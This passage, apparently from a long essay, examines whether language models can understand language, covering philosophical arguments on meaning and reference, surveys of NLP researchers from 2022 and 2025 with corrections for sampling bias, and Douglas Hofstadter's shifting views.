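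*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the formula on real models, from GPT-2 to Meta's Llama 2. On four broad collections of sentence pairs, the formula separated entailments from other pairs better than chance, and models that were better at predicting text generally gave better results. But the theory implied that an entailed sentence should be an unusually unlikely continuation, and the models instead gave such sentences higher probabilities than the others.

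Part of the explanation may be that people are more redundant than the theory assumes. Merrill and colleagues searched several kinds of published text for sentences that followed from the five sentences before them. These made up at least 0.2% of sentences in Wikipedia and 1.9% in a collection of news articles. By a rough estimate, they would make up less than 0.01% if speakers always avoided redundancy. People repeat themselves for emphasis, like the reviewer who complained about a lemon in his beer and added "Not an orange- a lemon." They also end with summaries and conclusions. Allowing for repetition did not account for the reversal, but allowing for explanations might, although it does not yet explain why sentences with "and" and "or" followed the original rule. The models' errors in estimating probabilities could also be responsible.

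So the assumption about speakers was too simple, and the doubts about large models were partly wrong. The experiment still supports the underlying idea that a model picks up some information about what follows from what by predicting text.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

A sceptic could accept all of this and reply that entailment only connects sentences to other sentences. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that such connections make up most of meaning. They note that "justice" has no object anyone can point to and that a perpetual motion machine cannot exist, yet both terms are meaningful. Even "postage stamp" is not tied to a fixed set of things, because a stamp could be made of glass, or be larger than a house for posting very large packages. People can recognise kinds of stamp they have never considered because they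 know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery.

Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. In Piantadosi and Hill's version, the meaning of a concept depends mainly on its relations to other concepts, and reference is one optional part of that role. They argue that text contains clues to these relations because people used the relations to produce it, much as the moon's movements contain clues to gravity. The octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut" because he doesn't know what one looks like, but people who had never heard of H₂O also lacked part of the meaning of "water", and nobody would say the word meant nothing to them. Piantadosi and Hill think researchers should study a model's internal states to settle whether it has learned the right relations.

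The most serious objection is that many different networks of concepts could be internally coherent. *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that something must connect at least some concepts to the world more directly in order to pick out the network that fits our world. A thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam illustrates the problem. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both would have drawn the same inferences from the word "water", even though it referred to a different liquid on each planet.

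Millière and Buckner (2026) raise a related problem in their survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The philosopher Ned Block's classic version of the theory required concepts to mediate between perception and behaviour, and language models have neither in any straightforward sense. These problems are good reasons to doubt that relations between words provide everything human concepts have, but much weaker reasons to expect a text-only model to give bad advice. People on Earth and Twin Earth would write the same instructions for putting out a fire with water, and the instructions would work on both planets.

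### Reference inherited from other people

Putnam used Twin Earth to argue for externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. He also observed that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they defer to people who know the difference. The philosopher Saul Kripke described chains of use that run from today's speakers back to when someone first named a thing.

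Mandelkern and Linzen apply these ideas to language models and conclude that the word "Peano" in a model's output may refer to Peano. The strings in the training data have histories that connect them to people and things, even if the model has no access to those histories. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen of text, and who learns to converse through it. They expect most people to agree that Izzy can refer to Peano, although he is as isolated from the world as a text-only model. On their account, whether a model can refer depends on whether it belongs to a community of speakers, as Izzy does.

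Critics reply that belonging requires intentions. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Mandelkern and Linzen say that the requirement cannot be very demanding, since young children refer to things without thinking about reference. They leave open whether models meet even an undemanding version. Millière and Buckner describe two other answers. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because engineers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp argues that borrowing a name does not require an intention.

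Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that models seem able to name things they have just made up, such as the parts of a picture drawn with keyboard characters. These names are harder to explain because no earlier speaker used them for those things, so the model could not have inherited their meaning. They suggest that it may be right to attribute intentions to a model if this is the most workable way to explain its behaviour, but that is a much bigger claim than saying that its words inherit their meaning from earlier speakers. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* takes the opposite side, arguing that neither deference to a community nor conceptual roles can make up for missing intentions, although people can still gain knowledge from what the models write.

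Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument implies little about what models can do. Luke refers to Peano even though his only substantive belief about Peano is false. A model could likewise refer to bears while knowing nothing useful about them, so accepting the argument gives researchers no reason to expect better answers from the next model.

### Similar structure in words and in the world

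Another reply starts from the fact that language models store words as points in a space with many dimensions. Words that occur in similar contexts end up close together. Since people use "red" and "orange" in more similar ways than "red" and "green", the layout of colour words may resemble the layout of the colours themselves. *The Vector Grounding Problem* cites experiments that found such resemblances for colours, directions and the locations of cities. A model with such a layout would capture something of how these things relate to each other, but not which word refers to which thing.

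Some proponents go further and argue that a learner might not need the key. Suppose three words lie at distances of 2, 3 and 4 from one another, and so do a camera's records of three colours. Only one way of pairing the words with the colours makes all the distances agree, so a program could find it without seeing a labelled example. If the three distances were equal, however, all six pairings would fit equally well. Piantadosi and Hill point out that programs can already learn to translate in a similar way, without example translations, by lining up the word spaces of the two languages.

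This reply challenges the claim that text contains too little information to connect words to things. Its main weakness is that similarity is not enough for reference. A doodle that matches the street plan of a town the artist has never heard of is not a map of that town. Likewise, something besides shared structure has to make the word space represent colours rather than anything else with the same structure.

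The method may also work only for some words. Colours and directions suit it because their relations to one another largely define them, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* allows that other areas of vocabulary may show no clear correspondence. With thousands of words and only approximate similarity, many wrong pairings could fit almost as well as the right one. Researchers therefore have to measure how widely the method works.

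### Grounding through training history

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière treat similar structure as one route to grounding and a model's history as another. They complain that researchers use "grounding" for five things. It can mean a connection from words to things in the world, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to the shared assumptions of people in a conversation, or to a store of facts. They argue that only the connection to things in the world solves Harnad's problem, because the others link one representation to another without explaining how either is about anything.

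This is why they think adding pictures is neither necessary nor sufficient. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a neural network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would have far richer data than any text-only model, but it would still learn from records of other people's contact with the world.

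Mollo and Millière draw on theories of representation in which an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so. For example, some cells in the brain's visual system respond to edges, and evolution selected them because they do. If such a cell fires when no edge is present, the firing is an error only because the cell has the function of responding to edges.

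Text-only models have an indirect causal connection to the world, through the people who wrote the text. It is less clear that their internal states have the function of tracking the world, because training to predict text rewards them for matching what people write. Mollo and Millière therefore focus mainly on models trained further with human feedback. If raters prefer accurate answers, this training favours internal states that help the model get facts right. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes, Mollo and Millière also think that some models can achieve grounding in limited areas without feedback.

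One worry is that raters reward what they believe, which is not always true. The argument also challenges Bender and Koller less than it may seem to, because they limited their claim to systems trained only on form. The two sides directly disagree only about those limited areas. Mollo and Millière also state that they are not claiming that models understand language.

### The debate in 2026, and what was available in 2020

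Millière and Buckner argue that much of the disagreement comes from assumptions about meaning that researchers rarely state. A follower of Kripke looks at where a model's words came from, while someone who thinks meaning depends on conceptual roles looks at how the model's internal states relate to one another. They can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether its output is meaningful.

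Millière and Buckner also separate what researchers can know about a model before training, such as its design and data, from what they can learn only by studying the trained model. They warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a model does nothing but predict tokens because developers trained it to predict tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists, along with conceptual roles and inherited reference, Ellie Pavlick's view that the question is ultimately empirical and that researchers should answer it by studying the models' representations. This seems right for some of the dispute. Experiments can show whether a model's internal states carry information about colour and whether the model uses it, but they can't show whether a name needs an intention behind it to refer to something.

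Most of these replies did not depend on a new model. Kripke and Putnam had published the main arguments for externalism by the early 1980s. Mandelkern and Linzen note that DeVault, Oved and Stone applied the idea to language software in 2006 and concluded that it did not help the programs of the time but could in principle help later ones. Block set out conceptual role theory in 1986. Grice's principles date from 1975, and the linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954 that patterns in how sentences occur together could serve as data about meaning. Merrill and colleagues' proofs of 2021 and 2022 required only mathematics. The argument from similar structure was also available in outline, though much of the evidence for it came from later models. Mollo and Millière's point about human feedback is most closely tied to a newer kind of system.

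A researcher who adopted a view based on inherited reference or conceptual roles in 2023 may therefore have changed their mind because of an old argument, and not because a forecast failed. Some people had already reached a more open position before ChatGPT. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long Stanford report, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and colleagues wrote that the best models still lapsed into incoherence, but concluded that scepticism about future models "may be premature" because they knew of no definitive reason why such models could not come to understand language.

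## What surveys of researchers show

The people who publish arguments about language models are not a random sample of those who study them. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey of AI researchers whose organisers called for more such surveys, writing that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out a wide range of views. The most useful survey on whether language models understand took place in mid-2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have asked researchers its questions again. Later surveys asked related questions, and the researchers who ran one of them concluded that opinion had moved.

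### The 2022 metasurvey

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies software for handling language. Julian Michael, who had written the 2020 blog post about Bender and Koller's octopus, led the survey, which ran in May and June 2022. The team called the survey a metasurvey because it also asked respondents to predict how other respondents would answer.

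Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each statement. The team left out a neutral option to make people work out which way they leaned. Anyone who could not choose could answer that the question was ill-posed, that they knew too little, or that they preferred not to say. The published percentages leave out these answers and count weak agreement as agreement.

480 people completed the survey. The team wanted the views of active researchers, so it reported results only for the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. The team counted 6,323 people who met that condition, so the results cover about 5% of them.

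Three statements dealt with understanding. One is that, with enough data and computing power, some generative model that learned from nothing but text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Another makes the same claim about some "multimodal generative model," such as one trained with "access to images, sensor and actuator data, etc." (An actuator is a part that moves something, such as a robot's motor.) The third is that researchers can "in principle" judge how far a model understands language from its scores on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) that involve only classifying or writing text.

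Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked respondents to use the word as they thought the field should use it. Many complained that this made the statements harder to judge, though only 3% to 5% called any of them ill-posed. The results therefore mix different senses of the word. Two researchers who expected the same behaviour from a future model could give opposite answers if one was thinking about correct use and the other about conscious comprehension.

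### An even split on a question of principle

The field split almost equally over whether a text-only model could understand language, with 51% agreeing that one could. The question was about what "some" model "could" do in principle, given enough data. Respondents who agreed could still think that GPT-3, the best-known model of the day, understood nothing, and those who disagreed could still expect later models to hold excellent conversations. So when ChatGPT arrived a few months later, it did not prove either half of the field wrong.

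Support rose to 67% for multimodal models. Roughly one respondent in six thought that images or sensors would make the difference, which fits Bender and Koller's concession that a model might learn meaning from text combined with other data. The remaining third denied that any multimodal generative model, even with enough data, could understand language in any non-trivial sense. They were more sceptical on this point than Bender and Koller, although some may have objected only to generative models and not to machines in general.

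Only 36% agreed that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure understanding. Michael and colleagues suggest that some respondents thought a model could learn things from text that nobody could measure using text. BERT's use of giveaway cues had given researchers good reason to distrust such tests. If many of those who disagreed later decided that models understand because scores on these tests had improved, they must have changed their minds about testing as well.

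Men were more likely than women to agree that a text-only model could understand (58% to 37%), and to agree with the statement about text-only tests (43% to 21%). The gap between regions was wider, with 61% of respondents in the United States agreeing about text-only models, compared with 31% in Europe. Evidence about the models is unlikely to explain this, because researchers on both continents read the same papers and could try many of the same systems. The cause may be different traditions in linguistics or different uses of the word "understand", but the survey did not collect respondents' reasons. People within each region also disagreed a great deal. The correlation between working in the United States and agreeing with the statement was only 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

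Respondents who thought a text-only model could understand were more likely to say that recent work was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (a correlation of 0.42), and less likely to think that the field would need explicit representations of linguistic structure (−0.38). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The team also searched for clusters of opinion and labelled the largest "Scaling Maximalism". The statement about text-only models had the greatest weight in that cluster.

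These correlations suggest that researchers' views about understanding only partly predicted their forecasts. Whether a text-only model could ever understand is a question of principle, while the need for linguistic structure is a prediction about engineering. A correlation of −0.38 means that the answers to one account for about 14% of the variation in the answers to the other (0.38² ≈ 0.14), so many researchers must have held the sceptical principle without the pessimistic prediction, or the other way round. Inferring a researcher's forecasts from their view of the octopus thought experiment would often have given the wrong answer.

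Michael and colleagues think it reasonable to treat the survey answers as something between belief and signalling, because a respondent may agree with a statement to show which camp they belong to or to push back against what they see as the accepted view. If so, a later shift in the answers might partly reflect a change in which camp was fashionable.

### Scaling, linguistic structure and what colleagues believed

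Two other statements in the survey were closer to forecasts. Only 17% of respondents agreed that, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, larger versions of established techniques would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Half agreed that solving some important problems would require "discrete general-purpose representations of language structure grounded in linguistic theory", such as explicit diagrams of a sentence's syntax. Agreement with this second statement was 65% among women and 42% among men.

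A similar share, 51%, thought that solving some important problems would require experts to build strong assumptions into the system, such as a universal grammar. 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from specific results in the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. Michael and colleagues found this surprising because, in their view, none of the most-cited systems of 2022 fit that description. Respondents seemed to expect the field to reverse direction.

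It is hard to say who was right. The 83% who rejected the scaling statement will be right if scaling leaves even one important problem unsolved by the end of the century. It is also unclear what counts as an "established existing technique". Developers built ChatGPT and the later reasoning models by adding new kinds of training to larger models, so either side could claim those systems as evidence.

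The statement on linguistic structure also refers to "some" important problems, so strictly it remains open. But developments since 2022 have counted against the expectation behind it, that models would stall unless experts supplied the syntax. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply by linguists to commentaries on their work, argues that today's models represent the kinds of structure that linguists describe, but in "a continuous vector geometry", meaning as positions in a space with many dimensions. The models acquired these representations in training. Anyone who agreed with the 2022 statement because of that expectation was wrong about capabilities, whatever they thought about understanding.

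The meta-questions show how well respondents knew their colleagues' opinions. For each statement, respondents estimated the share of colleagues who would agree by choosing one of five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). The team averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges.

| Statement, in short | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A text-only model could understand language | 51% | 49% |
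| Text-only tests can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |
| Scaling can solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should use more insights from neighbouring fields | 82% | 53% |

Michael and colleagues infer that the field knew it was divided on understanding, because respondents' average prediction closely matched the actual result. They may be right, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems. The average predictions for four very different statements all fell between 47% and 53%, which is what would happen if many respondents had little idea and chose the middle range. The actual figure for understanding happened to be in the middle too. Michael and colleagues raise the possibility that respondents guessed this way when explaining why so few issues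 turned out to be more controversial than respondents expected. Respondents who felt completely confident in their predictions were also less accurate than those who felt only slightly confident, with average errors of 20.9 and 18.5 percentage points.

Respondents misjudged their colleagues' views on scaling more than on any other question in the survey. They thought that almost half of their colleagues believed scaling would be enough, when fewer than one in five did. Supporters of scaling may have been more prominent on social media than in the field as a whole. This is a reason for caution about personal accounts of how the field changed, because a researcher who recalls what "everyone" believed in 2022 would be relying on a similarly unreliable impression.

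### Correcting for who answered

The 51% figure probably overstates agreement across the field, because researchers in the United States were more likely to agree and were overrepresented in the survey. They made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the ACL's members.

A simple correction gives an idea of the size of the problem. Let *x* be the average agreement among respondents outside the United States. The two groups together have to produce the overall result:

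0.58 × 61% + 0.42 × *x* = 51%

This gives *x* ≈ 37%. Now give each group its share of the ACL's membership instead of its share of the survey:

0.35 × 61% + 0.65 × 37% ≈ 46%

The share in favour falls from just over half to just under half, so it is unwise to cite the survey as showing that most NLP researchers thought text-only models could understand.

The correction is rough because it treats everyone outside the United States as one group. Researchers in Asia and the Pacific made up 26% of ACL members but only 8% of respondents, or about 26 people, including only about ten in China. The corrected figure would be about 42% if these researchers agreed at the European rate of 31%, and about 49% if they answered like Americans. Both estimates assume that everyone else outside the United States would have answered like the Europeans. The survey has too few Asian respondents to choose between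 the two estimates.

ACL members are also not quite the same population as recently published authors, so the membership figures are only a stand-in for that group. Michael and colleagues did not find the same problem with gender. Men made up 67% of respondents, roughly the same share as at an ACL conference in 2017. Students made up 35% of respondents but 53% of members, which could have affected the result if students and senior researchers disagreed about understanding.

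Weighting responses by country cannot correct for the 95% of eligible authors who did not take part. Some 37% of respondents heard about the survey through Twitter, and about three-quarters used the site for research. Much of the debate about understanding also took place there, so the survey may have attracted people who had already taken a side. Even a random sample of 327 would have a margin of error of about plus or minus five percentage points. The survey still supports the conclusion that the field had no consensus in 2022, which would hold under every plausible correction.

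### Researchers' views two years after ChatGPT

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. They recruited more widely than the 2022 team, reaching neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and philosophers as well as people in NLP and machine learning. The survey was mainly about intelligence. About 29% of respondents agreed that current systems based on large language models were intelligent, and about 40% thought future systems using similar technology would be.

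Answers varied by career stage. About 56% of students and 48% of postdoctoral researchers called current systems intelligent, compared with about 23% of senior researchers. Computational linguists were among the most sceptical, with about 14% agreeing, compared with about 45% of cognitive scientists. Højer and colleagues also asked respondents which animals and machines on a list they considered intelligent. Chatbots such as ChatGPT ranked below ants and above amoebas.

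The 16% of respondents who wanted to create intelligent technology were more likely to think it already existed. This may be because people who believe in a technology choose to work on it, or because working on it makes them believe. The survey covered a single point in time, so it cannot separate these explanations. The difference between students and senior researchers is hard to explain for the same reason. Students might hold different views because they entered the field when the models were already good, or they might become more sceptical as they gain experience.

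The survey by Højer and colleagues listed 13 possible criteria of intelligence, including "Language understanding (in your definition of this term)". Respondents ticked those they thought relevant to intelligence and, separately, those "lacking in the current LLM based systems (such as ChatGPT)". For understanding, 57% ticked it as relevant and 36% as lacking. Højer and colleagues call the second figure surprising, given how many published papers argue that models rely on surface patterns. They write that it "indicates a change since 2022" and cite the even split in the metasurvey.

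### Whether the 36% records a change

The two surveys posed different questions. The 2022 statement was that some text-only model could understand language, given enough resources, while the 2025 question was whether current systems lacked understanding. A researcher might have believed throughout that no existing model understood language but that a better one could. She would have been among the 51% who agreed with the 2022 statement and the 36% who ticked understanding as lacking in 2025. Comparing the two results would make her seem to have become a sceptic, although her view had not changed.

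The surveys also asked about different kinds of systems. By late 2024 ChatGPT could work with images, so it was not a text-only model, and the nearest equivalent in 2022 is the multimodal statement, which 33% of respondents rejected. Comparing this with the later 36% suggests hardly any change. That comparison isn't fair either, because the 2022 statement was about what is possible and the later question was about a system that already existed, but it shows how much the apparent change in opinion depends on which 2022 figure is used.

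Another problem is that Højer and colleagues recorded only which items respondents ticked as lacking in ChatGPT. Someone who left the box for language understanding empty might have believed that ChatGPT understands language, been unsure, thought the question confused, or moved quickly down the list. Empty boxes were common even for embodiment, which the survey defined as "being situated in a physical environment" and which plainly does not apply to ChatGPT. Only 53% of respondents ticked it as lacking, and presumably very few of the other 47% thought that ChatGPT had a body.

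This could change the estimate a lot. If everyone who thought understanding was lacking ticked the box, 36% held that view. If they ticked it only as reliably as respondents ticked embodiment, the share would be 36 ÷ 0.53, or about 68%. In 2022, 49% denied that a text-only model could understand, so the 2025 result is compatible with a fall in scepticism, no change or a rise.

Højer and colleagues could reply that embodiment is a special case. Only 23% of respondents thought it relevant to intelligence, so others may have left it unticked for that reason, whereas most thought understanding was relevant. This is a fair reply, and 68% is probably too high. But at least 30% of respondents ticked embodiment as lacking without ticking it as relevant, so respondents did not simply ignore criteria they considered irrelevant. Even more respondents ticked consciousness as lacking (63%) than embodiment,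 although ChatGPT's lack of a body is much less open to dispute than its lack of consciousness. The ticks seem to reflect partly what respondents believed and partly what they thought worth pointing out.

The respondents also came from different groups. The 2022 figures cover published NLP authors, more than half of them in the United States. Højer and colleagues recruited through Bluesky, LinkedIn, mailing lists and their own networks, and most of their respondents worked in north-western Europe or North America. The correction to the 2022 result shows that when Americans and Europeans differ by 30 points, a change in the mix of countries alone can move the total by several points. A larger share of Europeans would tend to hide a shift towards accepting that models understand, while a larger share of cognitive scientists might exaggerate it.

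Comparisons within the 2025 survey avoid most of these difficulties, because the same people ticked boxes in the same list. More than half ticked reasoning (59%), planning (58%), adaptability (55%) and generalization (54%) as lacking, and half ticked creativity. Fewer ticked language understanding (36%), problem solving (32%) or goal achievement (32%). So at the start of 2025, noticeably fewer of these respondents saw language understanding as a weakness than saw reasoning as one. The survey doesn't show what the same people would have said three years earlier.

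### Scaling, consciousness and distrust of tests in other surveys

For a panel report on the future of AI research published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community and received 475 responses, two-thirds of them from academics and just over half from North America (AAAI, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), over three-quarters of respondents agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI.

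The AAAI result resembles the 2022 result, in which 83% rejected the idea that scaling could solve practically any important language problem. But the two results don't show that experts kept their doubts after the release of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, because the two statements set different standards. A researcher might think that scaling will solve every practical problem in translation and summarisation and still fall far short of AGI. The AAAI's respondents also came from all parts of AI, including areas such as robotics and formal logic where language models were not the main tool.

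Neither question measures what respondents thought about understanding. Someone may believe that GPT-4 understands English and still doubt that a bigger version would reach AGI. Searle's argument allows the opposite combination, in which a program matches people at every task but understands nothing. The 2022 survey found that views on scaling and understanding were only loosely connected, with a correlation of 0.30, so doubts about scaling are weak evidence of doubts about understanding.

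The AAAI survey asked a question similar to the one about linguistic structure. It asked what share of the techniques in an AI system would need to be symbolic, meaning that they apply explicit rules to symbols, for the system to reach human-level reasoning. About 62% of those who answered said at least half. However, respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and only about 55% chose reasoning, of whom 79% said the topic was relevant to their own research. People who work on symbolic reasoning have an interest in the answer, so the figure is weak evidence of what the AI community as a whole thinks. The report gives the same warning about its questions on embodied AI, which 31% of respondents chose to answer. Three-quarters of that group considered embodied AI important for the future of research.

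Distrust of tests recurs across these surveys. In 2022, 88% of respondents thought that NLP focused too much on benchmarks. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, 62% believed that no existing test adequately measured intelligence. The AAAI found that 75% of respondents thought a lack of rigour in evaluation was impeding progress in AI research. This distrust helps explain why opinion could stay divided while scores rose. It also makes experts harder to judge, because a researcher who accepts no existing test of understanding gives others no way to show that she is wrong.

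The most recent survey, reported in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), is closer to the question of conscious comprehension. In 2025, Loakman and Lin asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public whether AI models are, or will become, capable of thought and consciousness. About half of all respondents strongly rejected the idea. The question combines the present with the future, and thought with consciousness, so the answers cannot show what practitioners think about language understanding.

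Loakman and Lin did find a clear difference between the two groups on creativity. Among the public, 74% strongly believed that AI models cannot be creative, compared with 32% of practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may define creativity as producing new ideas, without requiring intention or experience. If so, the two groups disagree partly about what the word means, as people do with "understand". The sample was small and mostly European, and the public respondents came largely from sites such as Reddit and a survey exchange, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

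Individual linguists have meanwhile published firmer views. *You Can't Fight in Here!* says it is "hard to maintain the view" that frontier models do not understand language at all. It adds that the models may understand differently from people, and that models trained on only as much language as a person hears might behave differently. The claim is about existing systems, so a linguist could accept it without having changed her answer to any of the 2022 questions. The paper is also one side of a published exchange in which other researchers disagreed, so it is no substitute for a survey of linguists.

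### How to measure a change of mind

The simplest improvement would be to ask the 2022 questions again in the same words. NLP researchers have already done this for reproducibility, with identical surveys in 2022 and 2024. If a new survey also recruited in the same way, many of the biases would be similar in both years and would partly cancel out. But Twitter's audience has changed since 2022, so the same recruitment plan would not reach quite the same people.

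A repeat survey of new respondents would still not distinguish researchers changing their minds from a change in who the researchers are. In the figures from Højer and colleagues, 56% of students and 23% of senior researchers call the models intelligent. If the field were 30% students and 70% senior researchers, the total would be about 33%. If students came to make up half the field, the total would rise to about 40%, even if nobody had changed their mind.

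Researchers have to question the same people twice to find out whether individuals changed their minds, because the overall figure can hide changes that cancel out. If 20% of respondents moved from no to yes and another 20% moved from yes to no, the overall figure would stay at 51%, even though 40% of respondents had changed their answers.

Asking the same people twice also makes small shifts easier to detect. With two separate random samples of 327, the margin of error on a change is about eight points. If the same 327 people answer twice, and 12% switch to yes while 4% switch to no, the net change is eight points and the margin of error is only about four. The margin is smaller because people who give the same answer both times add nothing to the uncertainty about the change.

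A useful survey would keep the 2022 statements for comparison, but because they never mention an existing model, it would add others about a named system, such as whether a particular version of Claude understands English. It would require an answer to every item, with "unsure" as an option, so that no one could read a belief into a missing answer. It would also ask respondents which sense of "understand" they meant and have them predict how models would do on specific tasks by given dates. Researchers could later check whether people who denied understanding had also expected the models to fail.

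Part of this is still possible with the original respondents. Michael and colleagues kept answers anonymous by default but let respondents identify themselves at the end so the team could follow up. Anyone who identified themselves could respond to the same three statements again, and their earlier answers would already be on record.

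## Researchers who said they had changed their minds

Surveys that question different people each time cannot show whether any individual changed their mind. Some researchers have said publicly that they changed theirs, and a few of them had given their earlier views in articles or interviews that can be compared with later ones. Dated statements from before and after are the best evidence of a change because they do not depend on anyone's memory. It also matters whether the person gave up a principle or only a forecast.

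The most discussed case is Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University. He won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in which he asked how a self can arise from a brain made of lifeless molecules. The book drew many people into AI research.

### Hofstadter's fears before ChatGPT

Hofstadter predicted in the book that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent. Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, had persuaded him of this while he was writing it. Experiments had shown that expert players recognise kinds of position at a glance. Programs instead searched through long sequences of moves, and Hearst argued that search alone would never match the best humans. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching.

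Hofstadter had also written that a program would need emotions like ours to compose beautiful music. Then he was deeply troubled when he played, on his piano, a mazurka in the style of Chopin by EMI, a program written by the composer David Cope. He later had a pianist play one mazurka by EMI and one by Chopin at the Eastman School of Music. Many of the teachers there took EMI's piece for the real Chopin.

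Melanie Mitchell, Hofstadter's former doctoral student and Krakauer's co-author on the 2022 article about the debate, tells these stories in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). In May 2014 she went with Hofstadter to a meeting with about 20 Google engineers, where he admitted he had been "dead wrong" about chess and said that AI terrified him. He feared that intelligence and creativity would prove too easy to produce, which would make the human mind a "bag of tricks". This frightened him more than the possibility that machines would turn on people. He strongly doubted the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that self-improving machines would soon overtake people, but worried that Kurzweil might be wrong only about the dates. Mitchell published her account before GPT-3 existed, so what later models did could not have influenced it.

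Mitchell wrote that the meeting made her examine her much calmer views. Those views do not seem to have changed much. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she was still explaining why AI does not "think" or "reason" as people do.

Hofstadter sounded more dismissive in public than he had at Google. In Quartz's *Q&A* (2017) he said that existing systems were not intelligent, and gave the example of Google Translate, which had translated a German sentence about a maid bringing in the soup as saying that she entered the soup. But he also said his expectations had changed. He had once imagined machine intelligence as a curve that rises towards the human level and flattens out just below it. After Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players at Go, he wondered whether the curve would pass the human level and keep rising, until people were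 to computers what cockroaches or fleas are to people.

A few months later Hofstadter published *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018) in *The Atlantic*. He had given the program a remark about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". The French words for "his" and "her" agree in gender with the thing owned, not the owner, so the program wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture", which doesn't show that one car is his and the other hers. When he wrote a French version that spelled out which car was whose, the program translated every item into English as "his own". It also mistranslated a passage from a Chinese memoir, turning a man who supervised graduate students into a graduate student.

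When a friend suggested that a database a million or a billion times larger might fix all this, Hofstadter disagreed. He wrote that understanding requires ideas, and that the network's statistics related words only to other words. This was a forecast, and he said he would "tip my hat and bow out" if a translation program produced an artistic novel in rhyming English verse. He had once spent a year translating Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into that form. He did not rule out that machines could understand, and he called it "facile nonsense" to say that computers are made of the wrong stuff.

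Hofstadter's scepticism in 2018 was closer to a hope than a confident prediction. He wrote that he checked reports of progress in translation partly out of terror and partly to reassure himself, and he ended by saying he fervently hoped that machines with real understanding were a long way off.

### Symbols that track the world

In June 2022, Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless" in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, because it had given earnest answers to his nonsense questions. He concluded that it had no concepts, only an enormous amount of absorbed text. He allowed that a network that could also see, hear and act might eventually form concepts. To be conscious, in his view, it would also have to know its own habits, strengths and weaknesses as well as people know theirs, a kind of self-knowledge he calls a "strange loop".

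A year later the podcast host Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter* (2023), asked him which ideas from his book mattered most for AI now. He brought up people who say everything ChatGPT produces is meaningless, and called their opinion "misleading and misled". To explain why, he described a program he had written in the mid-1960s. It built sentences by taking a random path through the rules of English grammar and filling each slot with a random word of the right type. Some of the sentences were long, funny and almost meaningful, so he wondered what his own sentences had that these lacked. He decided the program's words did not track anything. In his view, symbols gain meaning when they consistently run parallel to something in the real world over a long time.

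*Gödel, Escher, Bach* has a small example of symbols that acquire meaning by matching something else. A set of rules produces strings of hyphens, p's and q's, such as `-p-q--` and `--p---q-----`. The rules make no reference to numbers. But if p means "plus", q means "equals" and each group of hyphens stands for its own length, then every string the rules can produce is a correct sum. The second string reads 2 + 3 = 5. Hofstadter argued that the symbols inevitably take on a kind of meaning once someone finds such a match.

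By 2023 Hofstadter thought that language models were passing the same test on a far larger scale. They still made absurd mistakes, such as ChatGPT's supposed proof that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, although *n* = 1 gives 4. But the nonsense was becoming rarer and most of the output was coherent and sensible, so he felt he had to start assigning meaning to the symbols. He reasoned that if there is meaning there are ideas, if there are ideas there is thinking, and if there is thinking there is "some degree of consciousness". He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it the current systems were.

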